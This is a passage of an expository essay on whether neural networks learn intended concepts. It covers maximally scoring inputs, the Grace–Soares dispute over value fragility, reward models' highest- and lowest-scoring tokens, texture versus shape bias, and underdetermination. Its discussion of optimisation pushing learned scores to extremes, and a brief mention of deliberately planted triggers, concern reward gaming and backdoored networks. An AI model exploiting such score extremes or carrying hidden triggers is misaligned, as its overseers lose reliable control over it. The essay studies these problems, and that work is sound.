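| Caricature ($k = 1.5$) of a face at $x = 3$ | 3.5 | 5 | 99.3% | 0.32 |
| Highest score | 20 | 38 | Nearly 100% | About $10^{-70}$ |

No classifier that uses only $x$ could make fewer errors than this one, yet the input it scores highest is 18 standard deviations from the average face. A face would almost never produce such an input. It gets the highest score because a non-face would be even less likely to produce it, and the score depends only on the ratio of the two likelihoods.

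The three answers don't have to lie far apart, though. Images without faces surely vary more than faces do. If the standard deviation of the non-face images were 3 instead of 1, the best possible score would peak at $x = 2.25$, close to the typical face. The image that an ideal classifier rates highest might therefore be an ordinary face. The same may not be true of a trained network, because a search for the maximum can go beyond the kinds of input that its training covered.

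### The dispute over the missing nose

This distinction became important in an argument about whether AI systems could learn human values. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) lists gaps in the argument that superhuman AI would probably be catastrophic. Among other claims, she disputes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile. Yudkowsky argued that leaving just one component out of a specification of human values could lead to a future that people would find worthless. If boredom were left out, for instance, the best future by that specification might be one perfect moment repeated forever.

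Grace replies that one could equally call human faces fragile, since a face without a nose doesn't look like a typical face. But machine learning systems that learn to produce faces don't make that kind of mistake. Almost none of the faces on thispersondoesnotexist.com are blatantly misshapen, although she once saw one made of neon green goo. A child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose, just as a person writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom. A system that learns from a lot of data will instead make smaller errors spread over everything, and Grace sees little reason to think such errors would be disastrous.

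The AI safety researcher Nate Soares answered, "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". He accepted that AI systems can work out what a face is, but objected that if you ask one for the most face-like thing possible, the result does not look much like a human face.

Several people objected that face generators never receive such a request. The website used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to turn random numbers into images while a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell those images from real photographs. The trained generator samples from approximately the distribution of real faces. If you request a typical face by setting all the random numbers to zero, the middle of their range, the generator produces a normal human face.

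Soares's defenders replied that typical examples are of little use to a system that has to achieve something. A person who wants an excellent essay wants the one that does best by some standard of quality, not the most probable one, so the standard has to stay accurate even when a system searches hard for high scores. For faces, the nearest equivalent of such a standard is the discriminator. One participant predicted that the image the discriminator rated highest would look at least as weird as the fooling images from ordinary classifiers, but had not tested this.

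The critics answered that nobody has to search without limits. Many image generators combine a standard with a pull towards typical images, and they work well. In the invented example, this amounts to maximising

$$2x - 2 - \frac{\lambda}{2}(x-2)^2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the pull. The maximum is at $x = 2 + 2/\lambda$, which is 2.5 for $\lambda = 4$ and 12 for $\lambda = 0.2$. The defenders accepted that this works for faces, because a good face is also a typical one. They doubted that it would work for plans, since a plan that achieves something new may have to be unlike anything in the training data. A strong pull would rule such a plan out, and a weak one would let the errors back in.

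Another objection was that an intelligent system need not search for whatever most strongly activates its own concepts. People want good friendships, but they don't look for the person who would most strongly trigger their sense of a potential friend. With human concepts, too, such a search might turn up a poor example of the concept. Nobody knows what image would maximally activate a particular person's face-detecting brain cells, but one participant expected it to be grotesque.

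Faces may also be an unusually easy case, because people are excellent at recognizing faces and much worse at judging whether a plan or a future would be good. A network that learns from human judgements of plans will also learn people's mistakes, such as rating a terrible plan as wonderful. People make mistakes about faces too, but they agree far more about what counts as a face than about what makes a good world.

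The two sides were partly defending different claims. Grace's concerns what a learned model contains, and good face generators support it. Soares's concerns what happens at the extreme of a learned score, and samples from a generator say little about that. (There was also a disagreement about whether any of this was the main problem, since a system could understand human values perfectly well without acting on them.)

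### Looking for the most cat-like cat

An earlier online discussion had suggested a direct test of finding the image that most strongly triggers a classifier's "cat" output and checking whether it looks like a cat. The reasoning was that adversarial examples might turn up only when someone deliberately searches for them, whereas an AI system pursuing its idea of the good would simply maximize its score. If the highest-scoring image looked like a cat, then by analogy a world that scored highest on learned values might be good too.

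For standard classifiers, the results of activation maximisation had already been discouraging, since plain gradient ascent tends to produce unreadable images. But the outcome depends on how the classifier was trained. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used adversarial training, which minimises the loss on the worst small change to each image,

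$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(x+\delta,\,y)\Big],$$

instead of the loss on the image $x$ itself. Here $\delta$ is the change, $\varepsilon$ is its maximum size and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss for the correct label $y$. A network trained this way can't rely on faint patterns that a small change would erase. When Santurkar and colleagues used gradients to raise its score for a class, features of that class appeared in the image, and the results looked like animals and objects.

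The classifier labelled only 45% of ImageNet photographs correctly, so a network doesn't have to be accurate for its high-scoring images to be recognisable. These images scored 259 on the Inception Score, an automatic measure of image quality, ahead of the 233 for BigGAN, a leading image generator of the time. But the Inception Score is higher when another classifier labels the images confidently, and Santurkar and colleagues point out that their images are essentially adversarial examples, which often mislead other classifiers too. The images did much worse than BigGAN on the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far a set of images is from real photographs (36.0 against 7.4, where lower is better).

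These ImageNet pictures also don't show the highest-scoring input, because each search had to stay within a distance of 40 from its starting point, a blurry random image with the average colours and layout of the target class. In the one-dimensional example, a search like this starts near the typical face and stops at the edge of the permitted range, so the researcher's choice of range limits how extreme the result can be.

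In another experiment, they started from photographs and took 500 steps towards a different class, with a much looser distance limit of 300. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, two images of this size can be at most 388 apart, so the limit ruled out very little. The results still resembled the target class. This is the best evidence here against Soares's prediction, although the classifier had only nine broad categories, such as "dog" and "bird", and 500 steps may not have reached the maximum score.

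Santurkar and colleagues also report a failure that bears on Grace's claim. They trained a classifier to tell horses from zebras, using a different limit on the changes. When they tried to turn a zebra into a horse by raising the "horse" score, the network appeared to associate "horse" with blue sky. They blame the simplicity of the task, since a network can separate two animals by their backgrounds, and they expect richer datasets to prevent the problem. A concept learned from examples can therefore omit important features if the examples can be classified without them.

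### Readable images from an ordinary network

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, obtained recognisable pictures without adversarial training. They used CLIP and searched for an image that fits a description such as "a photo of a volcanic eruption in Iceland". Changing the pixels directly gave the usual noise. They then expressed the image as a sum of layers at every resolution from 1 × 1 to 224 × 224,

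$$I = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\tanh\Big(\sum_{r} \text{resize}_{224}(P_r)\Big),$$

where $P_r$ is the layer with $r \times r$ pixels and the function $\tanh$ keeps the brightness within range. They adjusted all the layers at once. At each of 100 steps, they also averaged the score over 32 copies of the image with random shifts and added noise, and over three CLIP models.

Averaging over shifted and noisy copies changes the score, because an image has to match the description in many slightly different versions. Using these copies and the three models gave the pictures some structure, but they remained incoherent and became recognisable only when the layers were added.

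Unlike the shifts and noise, the layers don't exclude any image, because the finest layer alone could produce every picture that the whole set can. They change how the search reaches an image. The 1 × 1 layer changes all 50,176 pixels together, so its gradient is the sum of all the pixels' gradients. If those gradients point the same way, the layer changes very fast, and if they alternate, as in a noise pattern, they cancel. The search therefore fills in broad shapes before fine patterns. The resulting pictures show that readable images with high scores exist and that a suitable search can find them. They don't show that CLIP's maximum looks natural, because the highest-scoring image must be the same with or without the layers.

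People's expectations also shaped the search in other ways. CLIP tends to give higher scores to images that spell out the description in letters, so Fort and Whitaker subtracted a multiple of the score for the phrase "Optical Character Recognition". For some pictures, they also added terms associated with attractive computer graphics. They report that some CLIP models were particularly bad at producing images, for no obvious reason, and say they don't have a full theory of why the layers help.

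These experiments partly support both sides of the dispute. High-scoring images can look right if the network's training or the search favours features that people can see. But people chose those constraints knowing what a volcano or a dog should look like, and could check the result at a glance.

### Words that reward models score highest

Some learned scores have no picture to inspect. Developers of chatbots often train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number for how good the response is. It learns from people's choices between pairs of responses. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers response $A$ to response $B$ is

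$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}},$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two rewards. The developers then train the chatbot to produce responses with high rewards, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Here, a system really does push towards the extreme of a learned score.

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, gave ten reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They used each model to score every possible answer of one token, which is typically a word or part of one. The vocabularies contain about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens, so the researchers could find the true maximum this way, whereas trying every possible image is impossible.

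The highest-scoring answers were sensible. One small model scored "LOVE" highest, followed by "felicity" and other forms of "love", then "wonder" and "hope". It also gave a high score to "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. Another model from the same developer scored "freedom" highest. When Christian and colleagues looked instead at the words fine-tuned chatbots were most likely to produce, they mostly found common words such as "The" and "A". For this prompt, the highest-scoring answer was therefore better than the most typical one, as Soares's defenders had said of essays.

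The lowest-scoring answers were more troubling. In the first model they were mostly slurs and words for violence, but they also included "blacks" and "pathologist". In the second they were mostly fragments of computer code, but "homosexuals" scored below "jihadists" and almost every other token. Christian and colleagues suggest that words for minority groups appear disproportionately often in the responses that people rejected during training, so the models learned to penalise the words themselves. This is a shortcut like the blue sky, and checking only the highest-scoring answers would have missed it.

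The models also tended to give higher scores to more common words, even after the researchers controlled for how positive each word was. Their scores for the "worst" thing were not simply the reverse of their scores for the "greatest" thing. Eight of the ten models distinguished more finely among positive words than among negative ones when asked about the greatest thing, and five showed the opposite pattern when asked about the worst.

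Mistakes are much harder to define here than for faces, because most people would agree that an image lacks a nose but not on whether love is greater than freedom. Christian and colleagues compared the scores with votes from an independent website where people choose which of two things they prefer, but such votes measure popularity and can have their own biases.

Searching only single tokens also severely restricts the possible responses. A vocabulary of 256,000 tokens gives about $10^{27}$ possible five-token responses, far too many to try, and the highest-rated one could be as strange as a fooling image. Christian and colleagues used a gradient-guided search for longer sequences and found similar biases, but that kind of search is not guaranteed to find the maximum.

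Some of the differences between the models seem to arise before they are trained on human preferences. Most reward models start as language models already trained to predict text, and Christian and colleagues found that reward models built on the same language model ranked tokens slightly more alike than their performance on a standard test would predict. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) combines the same exhaustive search with controlled training experiments, and traces value biases in reward models to that earlier stage.

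## Texture against shape

The classifier that apparently linked "horse" with blue sky had picked up a cue that is easy to separate from the horse. An animal's shape and coat texture, however, appear together in almost every photograph, so a network that relies on texture gives the same answers as one that relies on shape. To find out which cue a network uses, researchers make cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one class with the texture of another.

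### A cat in elephant skin

The standard version of the test comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018), which used style transfer to keep the layout of one image but give it the surface patterns of another. The best-known example is a cat with the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50, a standard CNN, labelled the original cat photograph "tabby cat" with 71.1% confidence and a close-up of elephant skin "Indian elephant" with 81.4%. For the combined image, its top three labels were "Indian elephant" (63.9%), "indri", a kind of lemur (26.4%), and "black swan" (9.6%), leaving about 0.1% for all other labels, including every kind of cat.

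CNNs recognised silhouettes and line drawings much less well than people did, but this might have been because the networks had never seen such images in training. Cue-conflict images reduce this problem because they are closer to photographs.

The experiment used 1,280 of these images, made from 160 objects and 48 textures in 16 categories. All four networks tested had classified every object and texture correctly on its own. Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and then clicked on one of 16 icons. They were told there was no right or wrong answer.

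Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

### What the percentage leaves out

These figures are the shape bias,

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t},$$

where $n_s$ is the number of answers that match the shape and $n_t$ the number that match the texture. (The 80 images whose shape and texture came from the same category don't count.) Answers that match neither cue drop out. Suppose one network gives 10 shape answers, 10 texture answers and 980 other answers to 1,000 images, and another gives 500 shape answers and 500 texture answers. Both have a shape bias of 50%, although the first hardly recognises anything.

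This also affects real comparisons. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) reports the two kinds of answer separately. The table shows percentages for networks first trained on ordinary labels, on detecting how far an image had been rotated, or on matching altered copies of the same image. The last two tasks use no labels. The researchers then retrained the final layers of every network on ordinary labels.

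| Network and first task | Shape answers | Texture answers | Neither | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, labels | 13.5 | 48.2 | 38.3 | 21.9 |
| ResNet-50, rotation | 14.2 | 29.8 | 56.0 | 32.3 |
| AlexNet, labels | 17.5 | 41.2 | 41.3 | 29.8 |
| AlexNet, matching copies | 12.6 | 29.5 | 57.9 | 29.9 |

The rotation task raised ResNet-50's shape bias by ten points, but almost entirely by reducing the network's texture answers. The two AlexNets have nearly the same shape bias, yet the second recognised far fewer shapes.

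### How training changes the score

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that CNNs learn textures because textures are enough to classify the ImageNet photographs used to train them. To test this, they used a style-transfer program to repaint every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that its texture no longer indicated its class. This program was different from the one that made the test images. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted photographs had a shape bias of 81%.

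They also tested BagNets, networks that can only use small patches of an image. The most restricted one, limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, included the correct label in its top five predictions for 70.0% of ordinary photographs but only 10.0% of repainted ones. A full ResNet-50 did so for 92.9% and 79.0%. Small patches therefore carry much of the information in ImageNet, and repainting removes most of what they carry.

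A network trained only on repainted images was less accurate on ordinary photographs than one trained on ordinary photographs (60.2% against 76.1%). Training on both kinds of image and then again on ordinary photographs raised accuracy slightly, to 76.7%. Geirhos and colleagues also credit a shape-based representation with making networks more robust to distorted images, but their results on a standard set of 15 corruptions are mixed. Training on both kinds of image lowered the error score from 76.7 to 69.3, while training on repainted images alone gave a score of 77.3. The variety of the training images may therefore have mattered more than shape bias.

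Hermann and colleagues found that less artificial changes to the training images have a large effect too. ImageNet training normally uses random crops, which can be as small as 8% of the photograph and often cut off part of the object's outline. Training on central crops instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%. They then kept random crops but added other changes one after another, with these results in percent:

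| Training | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops | 11.7 | 48.4 | 19.5 | 76.6 |
| Plus colour distortion, blur and noise | 20.1 | 35.5 | 36.1 | 75.9 |
| Plus crops of at least 64% | 29.1 | 30.7 | 48.7 | 73.5 |
| Plus stronger changes and longer training | 38.3 | 23.3 | 62.2 | 71.1 |

Here the share of shape answers more than tripled, so the network did recognise more shapes, but its accuracy fell by 5.5 points.

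The network's design mattered much less. Replacing every convolution in a ResNet-50 with attention, the operation that ViTs use, left shape bias about the same (20.2% against 23.2%). CNNs can also learn shape easily. Hermann and colleagues trained CNNs on large letters made of small copies of another letter, with either the large or the small letter as the correct answer. The networks learned to identify the large letter at least as accurately as the small one.

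Networks that classified images by texture still retained information about shape, so a texture answer does not show that a network failed to encode the shape. Using the output of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, a simple classifier identified the shape category of cue-conflict images 77.9% of the time and the texture category 65.6% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing.

### Removing one cue at a time

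A network's preference between two conflicting cues can also differ from its reliance on them in ordinary images. Suppose a network gives a class 5 points for the right shape and 6 for the right texture, and outputs the class with the most points. On cue-conflict images it always chooses the texture, so its shape bias is 0%. But if an experimenter removes the texture from an ordinary photograph, the correct class still gets 5 points for shape, more than any other class, and the network classifies the photograph correctly.

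*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures reliance directly, and also makes three criticisms of the original test. First, the test's textures contain colours and pieces of shape. The "texture" for bottles, for instance, was a photograph of many bottles side by side. Second, style transfer fills the background as well as the object, so texture takes up more of the image than shape does. Third, people answered by clicking on icons showing object outlines, which may have encouraged them to go by shape.

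Independent work supports the second criticism. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, removed the texture from the background of cue-conflict images and left the object unchanged. This raised shape bias substantially across 86 networks, by about as much as training on repainted images had.

Burgert and colleagues used 800 photographs from 16 categories and suppressed one cue at a time:

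- **Global shape.** They cut the image into 3 × 3 tiles and shuffled them.
- **Local shape.** They did the same with 6 × 6 tiles, which also breaks up the object's parts.
- **Texture.** They applied a filter that smooths fine detail but mostly keeps edges.
- **Colour.** They converted the image to shades of grey.

Twenty participants answered with written category names instead of icons. The table shows each viewer's accuracy after suppression as a percentage of its accuracy on the original images. The two ResNet-50s differ only in their training.

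| Viewer | Global shape | Local shape | Texture | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet (CNN) | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| ConvNeXtV2 (CNN) | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| ViT | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP (ViT trained with text) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

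Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape rather than texture, and that better training can reduce this reliance. CLIP's results were closest to people's.

The two manipulations differ in strength, which weakens the comparison between shape and texture. Burgert and colleagues found that the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while shuffling 6 × 6 tiles left about 18% of the shape. A network that relied equally on both cues would probably lose more accuracy from the shuffling. Shuffling also creates new edges, which can affect a network's answers by themselves, as the grid lines did for CLIP in the illusory-face experiments.

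Some manipulations are stronger than others, and comparing people and networks under the same one avoids this problem. When texture was suppressed, the ResNet-50 with basic training lost about 20% of its accuracy, while people lost about 2%. The network therefore depended more on fine surface detail than people did, though it also depended on local shape.

The pattern also varied with the type of image. Burgert and colleagues tested ResNet-50s on five datasets from each of three domains. On everyday photographs, suppressing shape hurt performance the most. On medical images, the networks depended more on colour, except for chest X-rays, which have no colour. On aerial and satellite images, they were the most sensitive to texture, probably because fields and residential areas have no characteristic outline. A strong shape bias would not bring these networks closer to the intended concept,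 since people would also need colour or texture to define many of the categories.

### Textures that people can't name

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked whether people can recognise the cues at all. Eighty-eight people named the shape in some images and the texture in others, using both the original cue-conflict images and a new set called REFINED-BIAS. Kim and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa,

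$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e},$$

where $P_o$ is how often two people give the same answer and $P_e$ is how often they would do so by chance. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Images | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| Original cue-conflict set | 0.728 | 0.294 |
| REFINED-BIAS | 0.984 | 0.797 |

If people use all 16 categories equally often, a kappa of 0.294 means that two of them name the same texture only about 34% of the time. This disagreement makes it hard to say that a network has wrongly preferred a texture. However, the low agreement may partly reflect the human preference for shape. In a control experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, people told to ignore the shape and report the texture still tended to report the shape. REFINED-BIAS makes the task easier because it presents each cue in a purer form, without a conflicting cue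 to ignore.

The new set has 6,000 images. Ten of its categories have distinctive shapes, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten have distinctive textures, such as strawberries and brain coral. Kim and colleagues also replaced the shape-bias formula. For each image, they find the rank $r_i$ of the correct label among all the labels the network can give, then average the reciprocals:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}.$$

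Ranks of 1, 2 and 100 on three images, for example, give a sensitivity of $(1 + 0.5 + 0.01)/3 = 0.50$. Shape and texture are scored separately, which distinguishes a network that is poor at both from one that is good at both. A network's shape preference is its shape sensitivity divided by the sum of its shape and texture sensitivities.

Restricting the labels also changes the measured shape bias. If a network's first choice is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", a test without a rabbit category records "cat". On the original images, ImageNet-trained CNNs averaged 4% shape answers and 21% texture answers when every label counted, but 20% and 30% when Kim and colleagues restricted the labels. By the usual formula, those averages correspond to a shape bias of 16% with all labels and 40% with restricted labels.

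An ordinary ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49 on REFINED-BIAS, almost evenly balanced between texture and shape, compared with 0.77 on the original images. Networks become less accurate when their numbers are stored at lower precision. As precision fell, their shape preference rose on the original test, but their sensitivity to both texture and shape fell on REFINED-BIAS, which is a more plausible description of a deteriorating network.

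Kim and colleagues validate REFINED-BIAS partly by checking whether it gives the results they expect, and some of those expectations are debatable. For instance, they assume that adversarial training should not affect a network's preference for shape or texture, although such training has made networks' synthesised images much more recognisable to people. The new test also uses different objects to measure shape and texture, so it measures how well a network can use each cue where that cue is distinctive, but not which cue the network would follow for a single object, such as a cat.

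### What remains of the 2018 claim

The original observation is still correct. Standard CNNs mostly label these style-transfer images by texture, while people mostly label them by shape. Burgert and colleagues reject the idea that CNNs are *inherently* biased towards texture, but Geirhos and colleagues had already attributed the bias to the training data and shown that the same architecture could learn to rely on shape.

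The broader claim was that texture matters more than global shape when CNNs recognise objects. The evidence for this is now much weaker, because the test images favoured texture and because a network that chooses texture when the two conflict does not necessarily rely on texture to recognise objects.

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Geirhos and colleagues define texture as a region whose statistics are the same throughout, so a crowd of bottles counts as texture. Burgert and colleagues count the contours of parts as local shape. A network that responds to the neck of a bottle could therefore be using texture by the first definition and shape by the second. Either way, it is responding to a small feature and may not be using the arrangement of the whole object.

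### The same pieces, a different animal

Doshi and colleagues tested sensitivity to arrangement with visual anagrams. Each is a pair of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces, which form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. An image generator makes them by gradually removing noise from a random image. At each step, it estimates how to make the image more like a wolf and the rearranged image more like an elephant, then combines the two estimates.

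There are 72 pairs covering nine animals. A network gets credit for a pair only if it labels both pictures correctly, so its configural shape score is

$$\text{CSS} = \frac{\text{pairs with both pictures correct}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

Guessing the two labels independently would score $1/9 \times 1/9$, or 1.2%. A network that ignored the positions of the pieces would give both pictures the same label and score zero. Unlike shape bias, this score cannot rise just because a network gets worse at recognising textures.

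| Network | Configural shape score |
|---|---|
| BagNets (three sizes) | 1.4% to 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/16, trained on labels | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14, trained without labels | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, trained with text | 77.8% |

Rearranging the pieces creates new patterns where they meet, and a network might have identified the animal from those patterns alone. The BagNets are a useful control because they can detect these patterns but not the whole animal, and they did little better than chance.

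The labels-only ViT and SigLIP are about equally accurate on ImageNet (76.4% and 75.0%), but SigLIP solved more than three times as many pairs. ImageNet accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a network uses the overall arrangement. The best networks came close to the human score.

Shape bias is not a good substitute for this test either. Across the 86 networks, its correlation with the configural score was 0.64, so each accounts for only about 41% of the variation in the other. Training on repainted images and adversarial training both raised shape bias a lot but had little or no effect on the configural score. A network can apparently learn to ignore texture without learning much about how the parts of an object fit together.

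Doshi and colleagues also limited which parts of the image DINOv2 could combine. When each patch could exchange information only with patches very close to it, the score fell sharply, especially when the limit applied to the middle layers. Blocking exchanges between nearby patches made little difference. These results are consistent with the network recognising the animals by relating distant parts, but the test covered only nine animals, and all the pictures came from one image generator.

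### Training on a child's view of the world

Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, tried to change what networks learn by imitating the development of human eyesight. Newborns have blurry vision, see little colour and miss faint contrasts. Lu and colleagues combined decades of measurements into curves for sharpness, colour and contrast from birth to the age of 25. They then matched each training image to the network's "age" by blurring it, blending it with a grey copy and removing its weakest patterns. In one version, the network aged two months with each pass through the data.

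The networks were ResNet-50s trained on 1.5 million photographs. Without the diet, the network had a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 63.0%. A mild version of the diet raised these to 0.70 and 65.0%. A stronger version raised shape bias to 0.83 but lowered accuracy by 4.3 points, and the strongest raised shape bias to 0.90, which is within the human range.

Most of the effect came from the development of contrast sensitivity, which alone gave a shape bias of 0.73, compared with 0.41 for sharpness alone and 0.85 for all three together. Lu and colleagues suggest that strong patterns in an image mostly carry the overall structure of objects, while weak ones mostly carry texture. Shuffling the order of the developmental stages led to fewer shape answers.

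They then used a test in which elements of a scene form a hidden shape that people recognise easily. An ordinary ResNet-50 identified 8.7% of the shapes, and one trained on repainted images identified 14.3%, despite its high shape bias. The network trained on the strongest developmental diet identified 36.2%, more than Gemini 2.0 Flash (21.2%), GPT-4o (15.2%) and Llama 4 Scout (12.5%), even though those models were prompted to look for a shape. This is a large improvement, but that network still missed nearly two thirds of the shapes, even with a shape bias close to a person's. The network trained on the mild diet, which also greatly increased shape bias, identified only 16.4%.

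Networks can also learn structure from drawings. In Li, Liu and Lee (2025), *Learning More by Seeing Less*, networks trained on line drawings before colour photographs developed a stronger shape bias. On a small dataset, their accuracy rose from 68.8% to 73.6% on photographs and from 16.7% to 29.5% on drawings. The order mattered here too, as accuracy on photographs fell to 13.4% when the photographs came first.

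### Asking a model to look at the shape

Large models trained with text tend to have a higher shape bias than ordinary CNNs. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) gave the original cue-conflict images to vision-language models from 2023 and early 2024. When the models chose from a list of categories, their shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%. For most of them, it was similar when they wrote a caption instead. CLIP, which supplies the visual part of many of these models, scored about 60%. The only models known at that time to match people's 96% were classifiers built from image generators. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) also finds that generative models have a higher shape bias than traditional CNNs, but with large differences between kinds of object.

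*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* reports that adding language to the training of image networks moved their answers on a small cue-conflict set markedly from texture towards shape, even though the finished networks received only images.

On REFINED-BIAS, Kim and colleagues found a clear preference for shape in every version they tested of DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. On the older test's images, two of the three OpenCLIP models showed no clear preference. Some large models may therefore use shape more than the older test suggests.

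Gavrikov and colleagues also tried to steer models with instructions such as "Identify the primary shape in the image." Asking for the shape often changed little, while asking for the texture had a larger effect. They then had a language model repeatedly write new prompts, telling it how each one had affected the answers. For InternVL-Chat 1.1, these prompts moved shape bias between 49% and 72% with little effect on accuracy. The search used the test images themselves, so the prompts may not work as well on other images.

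Prompts can have this effect only if the visual part of the model passes on information about both shape and texture. Yet the models' final answers showed little evidence that the two cues were closely matched. In LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the shape and the texture were the two most probable answers for only 17.7% of images, and the model usually assigned nearly all the probability to its top answer.

Instructions have a limited effect on people too. In the control experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, telling people to report the texture lowered their shape bias from 96% to only about 70%. Experimenters should therefore give people the same instruction before treating a prompt's limited effect on a model as a difference from human vision.

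## What behaviour alone cannot settle

The experiments so far tested networks on particular images. Testing more images narrows down which rule a network follows but never settles the question.

### Many rules fit the same answers

Let $f$ be the rule by which a network labels images, and let $P$ be a finite set of probes. For any image $x^*$ outside $P$ and any label $y$, there is a rule $g$ that agrees with $f$ on every probe, assigns $y$ to $x^*$, and labels all other images in any way. So the network's labels for the probes never logically imply its label for an untested image, which philosophers call underdetermination.

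There are $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, black-and-white images of ten by ten pixels. Even after a million probes, $2^{2^{100}-10^6}$ yes-or-no rules for classifying them still fit the results, and exactly half of those rules give "yes" for any given untested image.

The rules that remain can be plausible. Suppose two classifiers detect faces in a three-by-three grid of dark and light squares. The first checks arrangement and outputs "face" if both top corners (the "eyes") and the middle of the bottom row (the "mouth") are dark. The second checks top-heaviness and outputs "face" if the top row has more dark squares than the bottom row.

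| Dark squares | Arrangement rule | Top-heavy rule |
|---|---|---|
| Two eyes and a mouth | Face | Face |
| The same pattern upside down | No face | No face |
| Mouth only | No face | No face |
| One eye and a mouth | No face | No face |
| Left column | No face | No face |
| None | No face | No face |
| **Untested:** two eyes, no mouth | No face | Face |

The two rules disagree on 176 of the 512 possible images. The six probes look carefully chosen because they include an inverted face and faces with parts missing, so an experimenter who expected a network to use arrangement would probably accept them as confirmation.

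### How much simplicity and smoothness help

One reply is that most of the remaining rules are too improbable to take seriously. Suppose that before testing, an experimenter assigns a probability proportional to $2^{-k}$ to each rule that takes $k$ bits to describe. Adding an exception for one particular ten-by-ten image takes about 100 more bits, so the rule with the exception starts out about $2^{100}$ times less probable.

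If a network's score changes smoothly, its answer to one probe also constrains its answers to similar images. If the network answers "face" whenever its score is above 0, and the score changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between images, then a probe that scores $m > 0$ guarantees the answer "face" for every image less than $m/L$ away. But adversarial examples show that scores can change very steeply, so this distance may be tiny for an ordinary network.

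With random probes, we can calculate the chance of missing a difference between the network and a rival rule. If the two disagree on a share $\varepsilon$ of the images from some source, the chance that $n$ random images from that source all miss the difference is $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. Six random grids would fail to separate the two face rules only 8% of the time, so they would usually have done better than the hand-picked set. With $\varepsilon = 1\%$, 500 probes would miss the difference 0.7% of the time. Random probes can't rule out differences on images that the source rarely or never produces, such as the few points that the network trained on two spheres got wrong.

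The reply therefore excludes rules with arbitrary exceptions and rules that often disagree with the network on sampled images. It can't settle whether the network learned the arrangement rule or the top-heavy rule, because they are about equally simple. Training also doesn't necessarily favour the rules people find simple, as the network that sorted stars from moons by their location showed. Someone can also deliberately train an odd exception into a network, as with the planted triggers described below.

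### Different answers and different workings

Two systems can also compute the same answers in different ways, as the networks that counted white or black pixels did. No test of their outputs could tell those networks apart. The two face rules, however, give different answers for an image of two eyes without a mouth.

Whether a learned concept matches the intended one depends directly only on how the network labels images. Two networks that labelled every possible image the same way would have learned the same concept, even if they computed those labels differently. Internal workings still matter indirectly, because nobody can test every image, and knowing how a network computes its labels may help predict how it would label the untested ones. The next section covers evidence about internal workings.

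### When failure is misleading

A network can have learned the intended concept and still fail a probe. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) applies the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when prompted to use that knowledge. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" has made a performance error, since they know the past tense of "swim".

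Babies stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface, which suggests that they expect things to fall. So they may drop their favourite toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they don't know that the toys will fall.

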